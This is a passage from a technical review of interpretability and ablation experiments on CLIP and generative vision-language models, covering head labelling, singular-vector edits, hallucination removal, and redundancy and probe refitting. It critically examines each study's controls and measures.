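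4. Project the selected direction out of both the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeat from step 3.

The procedure is like finding covariance eigenvectors, except that it chooses only from directions that have a description. Some heads got lists of closely related descriptions. The top five for one head in layer 22 all described photos with a letter, and another head's list included an arch, a triangle, an oval and a sphere. Other heads got lists with no common theme.

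As a check, the researchers replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and everything else in the sum with averages. Accuracy was still 72.77%. But a head in this model can only add vectors from a subspace of about 64 dimensions, so 60 independent directions cover nearly all of it, whatever the descriptions say. The ChatGPT descriptions also worked better than common English words or random vectors at every number tested, from 10 to 60, which is better evidence that their content matters.

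A short list also leaves out much of what a head does. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, found that the strongest principal component explains only about 10% of the variance of an average head in the last four layers. Describing that one component gave almost the same list as TextSpan for the letters head, but the two lists had little in common for a head labelled "scenery".

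Later work extended the approach to other models. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP-type models and used ChatGPT to name the property that each head's descriptions share. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* interpreted vision transformers without a text encoder by mapping their components' contributions into CLIP's space.

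### Removing the heads for location

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to misclassify birds whose background doesn't match their type. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

The researchers read the descriptions, picked out all the heads for geographic or image location, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. Worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. The results for all four groups show how much of the background's influence remained:

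| Bird | Background | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| Landbird | Water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Waterbird | Water | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Waterbird | Land | 66.2 | 77.8 |

Both groups on the wrong background improved and the other two barely changed, so the edit did not simply make the model answer "landbird" more often. But the background still makes a difference of 22 points for landbirds, down from 47, and 14 points for waterbirds, down from 27. Removing every head that the researchers had labelled with location left about half of the background's effect. These heads clearly contribute to the errors, but the background must also affect the classification in other ways.

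The control leads to a similar conclusion. Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result, a worst-group accuracy of 57.7%. Reporting the best draw makes the control stricter, and removing the location heads still worked much better. Yet the best random draw raised accuracy by 10 points, compared with 25 for the location heads. In the smaller ViT-B/16, the best random draw raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 52.3%, more than half of the gain from removing the location heads, which raised it to 57.5%.

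### Dividing a head into singular vectors

Removing a whole head also removes anything else it contributes. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), the method of *From Weights to Concepts*, edits parts of a head instead. It works as follows:

1. **Isolate the value-output matrix.** A head does two things: it decides how much attention $\alpha_t$ to give each token $t$, and it transforms the token's vector $x_t$ with a fixed matrix, the product of its learned "value" and "output" matrices. SITH analyses only this second part, which doesn't depend on the image.
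2. **Apply singular value decomposition.** In ViT-L/14, each value-output matrix has 64 singular values $\sigma_i$, each with an input direction $u_i$ and an output direction $v_i$. The head's contribution to the class token is then

$$\sum_t \alpha_t \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x_t)\,v_i$$

3. **Describe each output direction.** SITH maps $v_i$ into the shared space, corrects for the modality gap, and approximates the result as a sum of a few concept embeddings with positive coefficients. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a collection of more than 1.3 million terms.
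4. **Edit the singular values.** Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero removes the $i$-th term and leaves the head's other 63 terms as they were.

The algorithm for step 3, called COMP, starts with the concept most similar to $v_i$. It then adds concepts one at a time, choosing each for how well it matches the part still unexplained, with a bonus for similarity to the concepts already selected, and refits all the coefficients after each addition. It uses several concepts because the nearest one can miss part of the meaning. For example, if a vector stands for "a red apple" and the collection contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest concept gives half of the meaning. COMP decomposed one vector from layer 22 into "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley". It decomposed another, from layer 20, into "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy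 duos" and "two credit cards", so that vector seems to stand for the number two.

However, five concepts with positive coefficients describe only one end of a direction. If $u_i \cdot x_t$ is negative, the head adds a multiple of $-v_i$. For example, in one head of layer 23, SITH's strongest output direction was labeled "men". Setting its singular value to zero would also delete whatever the head adds in the opposite direction, which the label doesn't describe.

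Like other weight edits, zeroing $\sigma_i$ removes only one component's contribution along $v_i$. Other heads can still contribute along the same direction, so SITH can't show that the direction as a whole is unnecessary.

### Waterbirds again

The last four layers contain $4 \times 16 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ singular vectors, too many to inspect by hand, so the language model GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each vector's five concepts relate to background or location, on a scale from 1 to 5. *From Weights to Concepts* set the singular value to zero when the rating was 3 or more, according to its supplement. The table compares the results with those of the earlier study.

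| Study | Removed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Weights to Concepts* | Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| | Random singular vectors, average of five draws | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| | TextSpan's location heads, set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| | SITH's background vectors | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | Nothing | 73.1 | 47.7 |
| | TextSpan's location heads, replaced with averages | 84.2 | 72.9 |

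Removing the same number of randomly chosen singular vectors made both scores slightly worse, so the gain of 22.7 points in the worst group depends on the choice of vectors. The control is only partly matched, because the random vectors may have different singular values. The result is still good evidence that CLIP's errors on Waterbirds depend on vectors with background labels.

The evidence that SITH works better than removing whole heads is much weaker. *From Weights to Concepts* credits SITH's 2.6-point advantage in the worst group to its finer edits, but the original TextSpan result is higher than SITH's on both measures. *From Weights to Concepts* recomputed TextSpan with heads set to zero, while the main text of the original TextSpan paper describes replacing them with their averages, which preserves whatever a head adds equally to every image. If that explains the 4.9-point gap between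 the two TextSpan results, the choice of replacement matters more than the choice between heads and vectors. A version of SITH that replaces each removed term with its average would settle the question, but it would need data, which SITH is designed to avoid.

### Unsafe content

The same method had much less effect when the target was unsafe content such as violence or nudity. This experiment used ViSU, a dataset in which each safe image and caption has an unsafe counterpart. The aim was to make the model retrieve the safe match even when the query is unsafe. The score is the percentage of queries for which that match is among the first ten results.

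| Model | Safe text query | Safe image query | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 75.1 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| OpenCLIP edited with SITH | 74.5 | 77.3 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, started from OpenAI's CLIP rather than OpenCLIP, so the comparison with it is only approximate. The first two rows compare the same model with and without the edit, which gained 0.2 points for unsafe text queries and 1.5 for unsafe images.

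The edit also did more than remove singular vectors. GPT-5-mini again rated the concepts, and a rating of 4 or 5 set the singular value to zero, but a rating of 3 set it to −1. Setting it to −1 reverses the head's contribution along that vector, and makes it stronger than before if the original value was below 1.

Information about unsafe content may reach the embedding by routes the edit didn't touch, such as the MLPs, the direct contributions of earlier layers, or vectors where it is present but not prominent enough to appear among the five concepts. Another possible reason is that SITH changes only the image encoder, so an unsafe caption has the same embedding as before. This would fit the smaller gain for text queries, though it doesn't explain why the gain for image queries is also small. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training a probe to distinguish safe from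 unsafe images using the edited embeddings. If the probe still succeeded, the information would still be in the image embeddings.

Editing the vectors with unsafe labels cannot change most of this retrieval behaviour. The Waterbirds result, obtained with the same method in the same four layers, doesn't generalise to other properties. Background may be especially easy to change this way, since TextSpan identified several late heads that specialise in places.

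### The part that no concept describes

COMP does not reconstruct every singular vector perfectly, even with 50 concepts per vector. *From Weights to Concepts* suggests that some vectors probably also encode "noisy" information, which is non-semantic or irrelevant to the task and has no counterpart in human concepts. In support, it reports that replacing the last layer's vectors with their reconstructions caused "negligible degradation" in zero-shot accuracy on four datasets.

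How much this shows depends on how much accuracy the layer contributes in the first place. The paper therefore also plots accuracy with all of the layer's heads set to zero. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the layer's contribution that the reconstructions preserve is

$$\frac{A_{\text{reconstructed}} - A_{\text{zeroed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{zeroed}}}$$

In a hypothetical case, accuracy is 75% originally and 74% with the reconstructions. If zeroing the heads lowers accuracy to 45%, the reconstructions preserve $29/30$, or 97%, of the layer's contribution. If zeroing lowers it to 73%, they preserve only half, and the loss looks small only because the layer matters little for the task. Replacing the heads with their averages would be a stricter baseline than zeroing them.

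Even a share close to 100% would only mean that these classification tasks don't need the unexplained part. The supplement offers some evidence against calling that part noise. Reconstructions with ConceptNet were more accurate than those with three smaller collections, including the 3,498 descriptions from TextSpan. With a smaller vocabulary, more of the same vector would count as noise.

Reconstructions were also worse in layers 20 to 22 than in the last layer. The supplement attributes this to two limits of the method rather than to noise. First, earlier layers tend to encode simpler visual features, which a collection of mostly high-level concepts can't describe well. Second, SITH maps vectors from these layers into the shared space with a matrix trained on the output of the last layer. Both limits could also account for some of the unexplained part in the last layer, because some visual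 features may have no name and mapping the reconstruction back may introduce errors.

### Noise relative to a task

Basile and colleagues call a head or MLP task-irrelevant if deactivating it doesn't affect performance, and noise if deactivating it improves performance. A component can therefore be noise and still carry accurate information. For example, the location heads are noise for Waterbirds because they encode the background, but they would be valuable for a task about backgrounds.

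One experiment kept only 5% of the attention heads in OpenCLIP ViT-L (about 19 of 384) and set everything else to zero, including the MLPs. The heads kept were those that best classified labelled images by themselves. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 73%, compared with 70% for the full model and 33% for the same number of random heads. Selecting heads without labels, by how closely each one's contribution correlated with the full output, gave an average of 71%.

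Matching the full model with only 19 heads is impressive. The evidence that the other components are noise is weaker, because accuracy improved on only three of the ten datasets. It rose from 54% to 85% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the average change across the other nine datasets was zero.

Part of the gain on MNIST could also come from setting the components to zero instead of to their averages. Zeroing removes constant offsets that favour some digits on every image.

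ResiDual, the paper's method, adjusts attention heads and MLPs instead of deleting them. It computes the principal components of each head's or MLP's output on ImageNet, subtracts the average output, and multiplies each principal component by a weight learned from labelled images. A weight of zero removes that direction from that head or MLP only. In OpenCLIP ViT-L, this raised average accuracy from 70% to 92% with 43,000 learned weights. Training a complete linear map on the final embedding gave about the same accuracy but used 590,000 weights.

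Reweighting the principal components of the final embedding instead reached only 84%. The difference was largest on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, with 64% for the final embedding and 86% for the separate components. A complete linear map on the final embedding reached 75%. Basile and colleagues suggest that the features needed for this task are missing from the output. Individual heads could still provide them, because contributions can overlap or cancel when the model adds them up. The result shows that the separate contributions contain information about the digits, but not that the original CLIP uses it, since the weights that bring it out came from new training with labels.

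### Heads that help accuracy and carry bias

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) introduces a metric for testing whether the heads with clear labels are also the ones that matter most. For each head in the last four layers, ChatGPT assigns a label to the top five TextSpan descriptions, and three language models judge whether each description fits that label. The head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of descriptions that all three accept. In six CLIP-type models, the researchers then disabled either the heads that scored 5 or those that scored 0 or 1.

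Disabling the high-scoring heads usually reduced accuracy more than disabling the low-scoring ones. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, disabling the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%, while disabling the low-scoring heads lowered it to 65.4%. But the comparison is uneven, because this model has ten high-scoring heads and only four low-scoring ones. One exception was the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, where disabling six low-scoring heads reduced accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 by 7.4 points and disabling 13 high-scoring heads reduced it by 3.9, so a head can evidently matter without having a coherent label.

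A fairer control removed the same number of heads, chosen at random from those without a score of 5. On average, this did less damage than removing the high-scoring heads, so the score does identify important heads, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

The effect of removing a head again depends on the task. On Country-211, where the task is to identify the country in which a photograph was taken, disabling only the location heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%. Heads of this kind were harmful on Waterbirds. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, disabling either the high-scoring or the low-scoring heads improved cat and dog breed classification by 2 to 3 points, so both groups count as noise for that task under Basile and colleagues' definition.

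Madasu and colleagues also argue that the high-scoring heads are the main contributors to social bias. They ranked face photographs by similarity to neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and measured how over-represented the most favoured group was among the top 900 images. After they disabled the high-scoring heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, this measure fell from 64.6 to 55.6 for race and from 40.2 to 38.2 for gender. The paper reports a reduction in all six models, but in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the measure for race rose from 59.3 to 59.8. Several other changes were smaller than one point.

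The bias experiments have no random control, which matters more here than it did for accuracy because a model that ranked faces at random would favour no group. Any edit that makes CLIP worse at matching pictures with words could therefore also make it look less biased. However, general damage doesn't predict the reductions in bias very well. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION lost 19 points on a food classification task, but its measure of racial bias fell by only 2.5. The ViT-L/14 trained on the same data lost fewer than five points on the food task, and its measure of racial bias fell by 6.3. Some of the high-scoring heads may therefore contribute to bias specifically. Showing this would require disabling the same number of other heads, preferably ones whose removal lowers accuracy as much, and finding a smaller reduction in bias.

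## Removal experiments in models that answer in text

In CLIP, deleting a component affects the prediction through a few dot products, so the size of the effect can often be calculated in advance. In a generative VLM, the edited vectors pass through dozens of layers of a language model, and editing the image tokens does not remove information that has already passed to other tokens in earlier layers. The model can also answer from the text alone, for example by giving the usual colour of a banana.

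For short answers, researchers often measure the effect of a removal by the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. A drop of 1 means that the answer's probability falls to 37% of its previous value, for example from 0.90 to 0.33 or from 0.030 to 0.011. Only the first drop is likely to change the model's answer. For captions, a common measure is CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with human annotations of the picture. Its instance score is the percentage of named objects that are not in the picture, and its sentence score is the percentage of captions that name at least one such object. Very short captions do well on both scores, so researchers also report recall, the percentage of pictured objects that the captions name.

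### Image classes in LLaVA-Next

Rajaram and colleagues ran several tests. Their zeroing experiment suggested that image information moves into LLaVA-Next's text tokens by about layer 12. They also used probes to identify an object's class, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes, from the average of the image tokens at each layer. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained on features from image-only encoders, so the class is clearly present in the image tokens.

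To test whether the model can use this information, the researchers added a direction instead of removing one. They added the difference between the average vectors of two classes to every image token. GPT-4o-mini rated how far the model's answers moved towards the new class and whether they stayed coherent. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The later layers evidently respond to the added direction and combine it with the rest of the scene. This doesn't show that they rely on the same direction when the image tokens are unedited.

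Steering worked best in the early layers and became less effective with depth, although probes could still decode the class in late layers. The image tokens in those late layers therefore contain class information that has little influence on the description.

The source of the direction also made a large difference. Directions computed from the class names, using either the model's output matrix or its internal vectors for the words, steered no better than random ones. An experimenter who tried only these might have concluded that LLaVA-Next doesn't use class information in its image tokens.

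How visual information reaches the answer may also depend on the question. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which naming an object relied on the image tokens, while spatial judgements used visual information that had already moved to the question's tokens. Removing information from the image tokens in late layers could therefore harm object naming but leave spatial judgements intact.

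### Erasing hallucinated objects

A VLM hallucinates an object when it describes something that isn't in the picture. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) tried to erase such objects from the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and another generative VLM, InstructBLIP. They first used the logit lens, applying each model's output matrix to the image tokens at every layer to get a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The highest probability for an object's name, across all image tokens and layers, tended to be greater when the object was in the picture.

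Their editing method, ProjectAway, takes the language model's internal vector $t$ for the object's name. It changes every image token $k$ that has a positive dot product with $t$:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the usual projection. But the researchers chose the settings with the largest effect, $\alpha = 1.5$ for InstructBLIP and $\alpha = 3.5$ for LLaVA. These turn a component of 2 into −1 in InstructBLIP and −5 in LLaVA. Because the edit reverses the component instead of deleting it, the experiment doesn't show what the models do without the component.

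The researchers removed one object at a time from the models' representations of 5,000 COCO images. Hallucinated objects disappeared from the caption in 83% of cases for InstructBLIP and 86% for LLaVA, while real objects disappeared in only 16% and 7%. When the researchers used the human annotations to find and erase all of an image's hallucinated objects at once, the CHAIR sentence score fell from 54.1 to 33.2 for InstructBLIP and from 51.1 to 35.5 for LLaVA. The number of correctly named objects barely changed.

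This is evidence that the models use the edited component when they name an absent object. It doesn't show that the information about the object is located there, and for real objects it suggests otherwise, because the models usually named them even after the edit had reversed the component. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because the image tokens represent them more weakly. Another possible explanation is that the models often choose a hallucinated object by such a small margin that almost any disturbance would change the choice. Erasing the vector of an unrelated object and counting how often the hallucination still disappears would distinguish between these explanations.

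The LLaVA edit took place at layer 19, which seems to conflict with the finding that zeroing the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affects LLaVA-Next. The two experiments used different models, but the difference in what they measured probably matters more. The zeroing experiment scored only coherence, so late image tokens may still affect which objects the model names.

### Removing the main directions of text

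In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) remove the same few directions, shared by text in general, whichever object the model hallucinates. They argue that training pushes image tokens too close to text tokens, so the image tokens pick up statistical patterns from language, such as which objects people tend to mention together, that obscure visual detail.

To estimate the text subspace, the researchers take captions from the pretraining data, embed their tokens, and compute the average $m$ and the principal components $k_1, k_2, \ldots$, ordered by variance. They then edit each image token $v$ along the top $n$ components:

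$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

Saini and colleagues chose the top components because these seemed to capture features that different texts share. The top components from different caption datasets nearly coincided, while the lower ones varied with the dataset. In the early and middle layers, image tokens lay largely within the text subspace, but much less so when they left out its top components. Leaving out directions can only lower this overlap, so the size of the drop matters more than the fact that it occurred.

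However, the formula doesn't quite fit the explanation. After the edit, every image token has the same component along $k_i$ as the average caption token, $m\cdot k_i$. The edit therefore moves image tokens closer to the average text token and eliminates the modality gap along the removed directions. The image tokens lose their variation along the directions in which text varies most.

The models hallucinated less after the edit, without any retraining:

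| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, instance score (lower is better) | 10.4 → 8.2 | 15.8 → 13.0 |
| CHAIR, sentence score (lower is better) | 35.2 → 29.8 | 52.8 → 45.6 |
| Recall | 67.1 → 67.5 | 77.9 → 75.1 |
| POPE (hallucination benchmark) | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| MME (general benchmark) | 2,328 → 2,355 | 1,763 → 1,771 |
| MMBench (general benchmark) | 81.1 → 83.3 | 62.0 → 63.7 |

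LLaVA's lower recall means its captions also mention fewer real objects, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. LLaVA named about 19 absent objects for every 100 real ones before the edit and 15 after. In pictures with a dining table but without the objects that often accompany one, such as cups and bottles, the model's rate of hallucinating those objects fell by more than half on average.

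The models' answers change when these components are removed, which supports the claim that the models use something in them. The results are weaker evidence that this something is a bias from language. Saini and colleagues compare their edit with four other methods for reducing hallucination, but not with removing equally strong directions chosen in some other way. One of the four, DMAS, steers the model's activations and scored 88.3 on POPE with Qwen, almost the same as the 88.4 for their edit, so an improvement of this size evidently doesn't require deleting text directions.

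The researchers also trained linear probes to detect 80 kinds of object in the image tokens, and the probes did better after the removal at every depth of the language model. The word "overwrites" in the title is too strong, because the visual detail must have been present before the edit. Projection can't add information to a vector, so it can only have made the detail easier for the probes to detect.

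The logit lens gave a similar result. In the examples shown, patches that had decoded to words such as "a" or "in" decoded to "bench" or "refrigerator" after the removal. Huang and Wang got a comparable improvement in Qwen3-VL-8B without deleting any direction. They averaged the image tokens of each picture and used a related method to read words from the result. Subtracting the average over other photographs raised the share of pictures with the object's name among the top ten words from 0.8% to 69.5%. So a component shared by all images can hide an object's name even if it has nothing to do with language bias. However, subtracting the average didn't help when they read the tokens one by one, as Saini and colleagues did.

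Saini and colleagues also removed the top two components while retraining the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. On two captioning datasets, this raised the quality score by 1.7 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary retraining on the same data. This result is weaker evidence of what the original models use, because the retrained layer could adapt to the missing directions.

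### Replacing the tokens of one object

In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced only the image tokens that cover the object in question. They used 3,500 questions from GQA, a dataset that breaks each question into steps and marks the relevant objects with boxes. For example, "Is the object to the left of the red chair made of wood?" requires the model to select the chair, find the object to its left, and verify the material. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose language model has 36 layers.

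Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the positions of all image tokens, $\mathcal{B}$ the positions inside the object's box, and $H_j^{(\ell)}$ the vector at position $j$ in layer $\ell$. The experiment replaces every vector in $\mathcal{B}$ with the average over the whole picture:

$$\mu^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}} H_j^{(\ell)}$$

The effect is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ about image $I$:

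$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \log p(a\mid I,q) - \log p\big(a\mid I,q;\ \mathcal{B}\text{ replaced at layer }\ell\big)$$

Gupta and colleagues edited one layer at a time and took the largest of the 36 drops. The average vector keeps general information about the scene and should be fairly similar to the inputs that later layers normally receive. But it also contains part of the object. A bus that covers 40% of the image tokens contributes 40% of the average, so the method removes large objects less thoroughly than small ones.

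| Step tested | Accuracy | Largest drop, model right | Largest drop, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select an object | 60.4% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Resolve a spatial relation | 44.8% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Verify a property or relation | 86.4% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Name an attribute | 67.4% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Check whether an object exists | 82.5% | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Choose between alternatives | 89.4% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
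| Filter objects by an attribute | 90.0% | 0.21 | 0.22 |

For the first five steps, the model clearly uses the object's tokens. A drop of 0.98 makes the correct answer 38% as probable as it was before the edit. The drops of 0.2 to 0.3 in the last two rows may mean very little, because the largest of 36 measurements will usually be above zero even if the edit has no systematic effect.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that the last two columns differ because, when the model fails to select an object, it never came to depend on the object's tokens. However, some of the difference comes from how the drop is calculated. Suppose that without the object's tokens the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. If it originally gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the drop is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$. If it originally gave the correct answer 0.3, and so answered wrongly, the drop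 is −0.51. Correct answers will therefore tend to show larger drops.

For spatial relations, the drop is larger when the model is wrong, but the difference is small (0.17 standard deviations). The researchers suggest that in these cases the model keeps using the object's appearance when it should be working out the relation.

A control that replaced the object's tokens with zeros instead of the average supports only part of the pattern. The difference between right and wrong answers was again significant for spatial relations, at 0.35 standard deviations, and was also significant for existence questions. Filtering still showed no significant difference, but choosing between alternatives now did, at 0.43. The paper reports only the sizes of these differences, not their directions, and gives no zero-replacement result for selecting an object, which had the largest difference in the main experiment.

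Gupta and colleagues attribute the small drops for choosing and filtering to knowledge from language. But when they replaced the whole image with grey or noise, accuracy on the choice questions fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two options would give. The model therefore needs the picture to answer these questions, even though it can apparently do without the object's tokens at any single layer.

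To test one route by which the object's tokens could affect the answer, the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to them, again one layer at a time. For the first four steps in the table, this lowered the log-probability by no more than 0.3 on average, while replacing the tokens lowered it by 0.5 to 1.1. Much of the object's influence probably reaches the answer through other tokens or through several layers. The experiments show that the model uses information at the object's tokens, but not that the information is only there.

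The pattern also depends on the model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of the interventions showed a significant difference between right and wrong answers for selecting objects or resolving relations. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's tokens for different objects are about four times as distinct as LLaVA's, so replacing one object's tokens in LLaVA may remove less information unique to that object.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency

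Huang and Wang tested both whether an answer fails without a component and whether the component alone can restore it. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B images of 50 national flags and asked for the capital of each country. The model has to recognise the country before it can name the capital, so they could test the component for the capital (a direct test) or the one for the country (a one-step test).

They derive a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Let $J_\ell$ be a matrix that describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the vector at the final layer, averaged over many inputs, and let $u_w$ be the row for word $w$ in the output matrix. The direction for $w$ is $J_\ell^\top u_w$, scaled to length 1. Moving along it raises the word's approximate score faster than moving in any other direction. A greedy search then selects at most 35 words whose directions best reconstruct the difference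 between one flag's vector and the average for other flags. For Canada, the selected words included "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple".

Let $P$ be the projection onto the chosen directions, $h$ the vector from the run with the flag, and $\bar h$ the vector from a run with a plain grey image and the same question. The study includes only questions that the model answers correctly with the flag and incorrectly with the grey image. The necessity test continues the flag run with

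$$(I-P)\,h + P\bar h$$

and the component passes if the answer becomes wrong. The sufficiency test continues the grey run with

$$(I-P)\,\bar h + Ph$$

and the component passes if the answer becomes correct.

In the direct test, restoring the component for the capital recovered nearly every answer. Replacing it disrupted more answers as the number of directions grew, and in most of those cases restoring it also recovered the answer. The high recovery rate is unsurprising because the directions for "Ottawa" are defined as those that make the model more likely to output "Ottawa".

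The one-step test is more informative. With up to 35 directions, restoring the country component recovered about 85% of the answers. The component was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases, so in about 70% it was sufficient but not necessary. With at most 50 flags, the 15% is no more than seven or eight answers.

Suppose a model stores the country in two places and needs only one of them to name the capital. Replacing either copy leaves the answer intact, and restoring either one in the grey run brings the answer back. A researcher who ran only the necessity test would conclude that the model doesn't use that copy, while one who ran only the sufficiency test might conclude that this is where the model stores the country. If the model instead needed both places, because one held the continent and the other the colours of the flag, replacing either would destroy the answer, but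 restoring only one wouldn't recover it.

The one-step result resembles the case with two copies. The country component can support the answer, but something outside it usually can too. That other source may be a second representation of the country, or the capital itself if the model has already worked it out elsewhere. The recovery rate could also be a little too high, because the directions for words related to Canada may overlap with the direction for "Ottawa". Restoring the country component would then also restore part of the answer.

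Huang and Wang also replaced one country's component with another's. With the Canadian flag still in the picture, inserting the component for Australia changed the capital the model named from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". Sets of five directions per country redirected nearly every answer of this kind, while sets of about eight directions for different forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half, so the number of directions doesn't explain the effect. This is good evidence that the model can use the country component to work out the capital. As with the recoloured objects in DeepStack, it doesn't show that the information is located only there.

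The researchers repeated the one-step necessity and sufficiency tests on nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, with up to 25 directions. In each family, replacing the country component disrupted fewer answers in the larger models. Sufficiency rose with size in Gemma and DeepSeek but fell in Qwen. A component could often restore the answer even though removing it did not disrupt the answer, especially in the larger Gemma and DeepSeek models.

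## Redundancy: information that survives the removal

Removals were often harmless in Huang and Wang's experiment with flags. A removal can be harmless even if the model uses the deleted information, as long as enough of that information remains elsewhere.

### A variable stored twice

Jiang gives a small example in *Refit the Probe*. Let $y$ be +1 for a red bird and −1 for a blue one, and suppose a layer stores $y$ in two coordinates, $h = (y, y)$. A probe that reads the first coordinate is always right. Projecting that coordinate out leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one that reads the second coordinate is always right.

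The effect on the model's answers depends on which coordinates the later layers read. If they read only the deleted first coordinate, accuracy falls to chance, although the second coordinate still encodes the colour. If they read only the second, the answers don't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use colour. If they add the two coordinates, their input falls from $2y$ to $y$. The sign is still correct, so accuracy stays the same even though the model did use the deleted coordinate.

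The example requires a probe that ignores one of the copies. Many probes would give identical copies equal weight, and projecting out the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ would then delete both. But copies in a trained network are unlikely to be identical. Suppose the first has noise with standard deviation 0.1 and the second has noise with standard deviation 0.2. The best linear probe gives the cleaner copy more weight, with weights proportional to $(4, 1)$. Projecting out that direction moves the class averages from $\pm(1, 1)$ to about $\pm(-0.18,\ 0.71)$. They are still 3.7 standard deviations from the midpoint, so a refitted probe is 99.99% accurate.

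### Refitting the probe in trained networks

Jiang looked for this effect in small networks that process sequences of symbols. He did not test any VLMs. There were three main tasks:

- **Parity:** say whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even.
- **$S_3$:** keep track of the order of three items after a series of rearrangements, which gives six possible answers.
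- **Dyck:** give the current nesting depth in a string of brackets, from 0 to 10.

The models were a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which read a sequence by updating a fixed-size state) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Each had four layers and used 128 numbers to represent each token. Jiang trained each model from four random starting points, or seeds.

He first projected out a single probe direction and refitted the probe. In 58 of the 60 combinations of task, model and seed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On Dyck, this deletion cost the models close to a third of their accuracy, although the depth was still fully readable. On Parity and $S_3$ it cost at most 4.9%, which many researchers would take as evidence that the models didn't use the information. (An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for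 the transformer on Parity, which doesn't fit that range.)

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to remove up to 100 directions, stopping once new probes performed at chance. As a control, he deleted random subspaces of the same size. The table gives averages over the four seeds. The relative drop is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the deletion removes.

| Task and model | Directions deleted, of 128 | Refitted probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspace |
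|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| $S_3$, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| $S_3$, Mamba | 97 | 0.22 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

In nine of the ten combinations of model and task for Parity and $S_3$, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing the random subspaces caused a drop of at most 0.04. This reverses the conclusion from the single-direction test. Dyck needs a fairer comparison, because deleting any 100 of the 128 directions does a lot of damage. With only 32 deleted, the transformer's drop was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. For the LSTM, the figures were 0.57 and 0.28, which is much weaker evidence.

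These are good reasons to believe the models use something in the deleted subspaces, but they don't always show that the models failed because the information was gone. After the deletion, the LSTM's accuracy on Parity was only about 52%, but a new probe still recovered the parity with 86% accuracy. Jiang's own objection to single-direction tests applies here too, because the target was still available in linear form.

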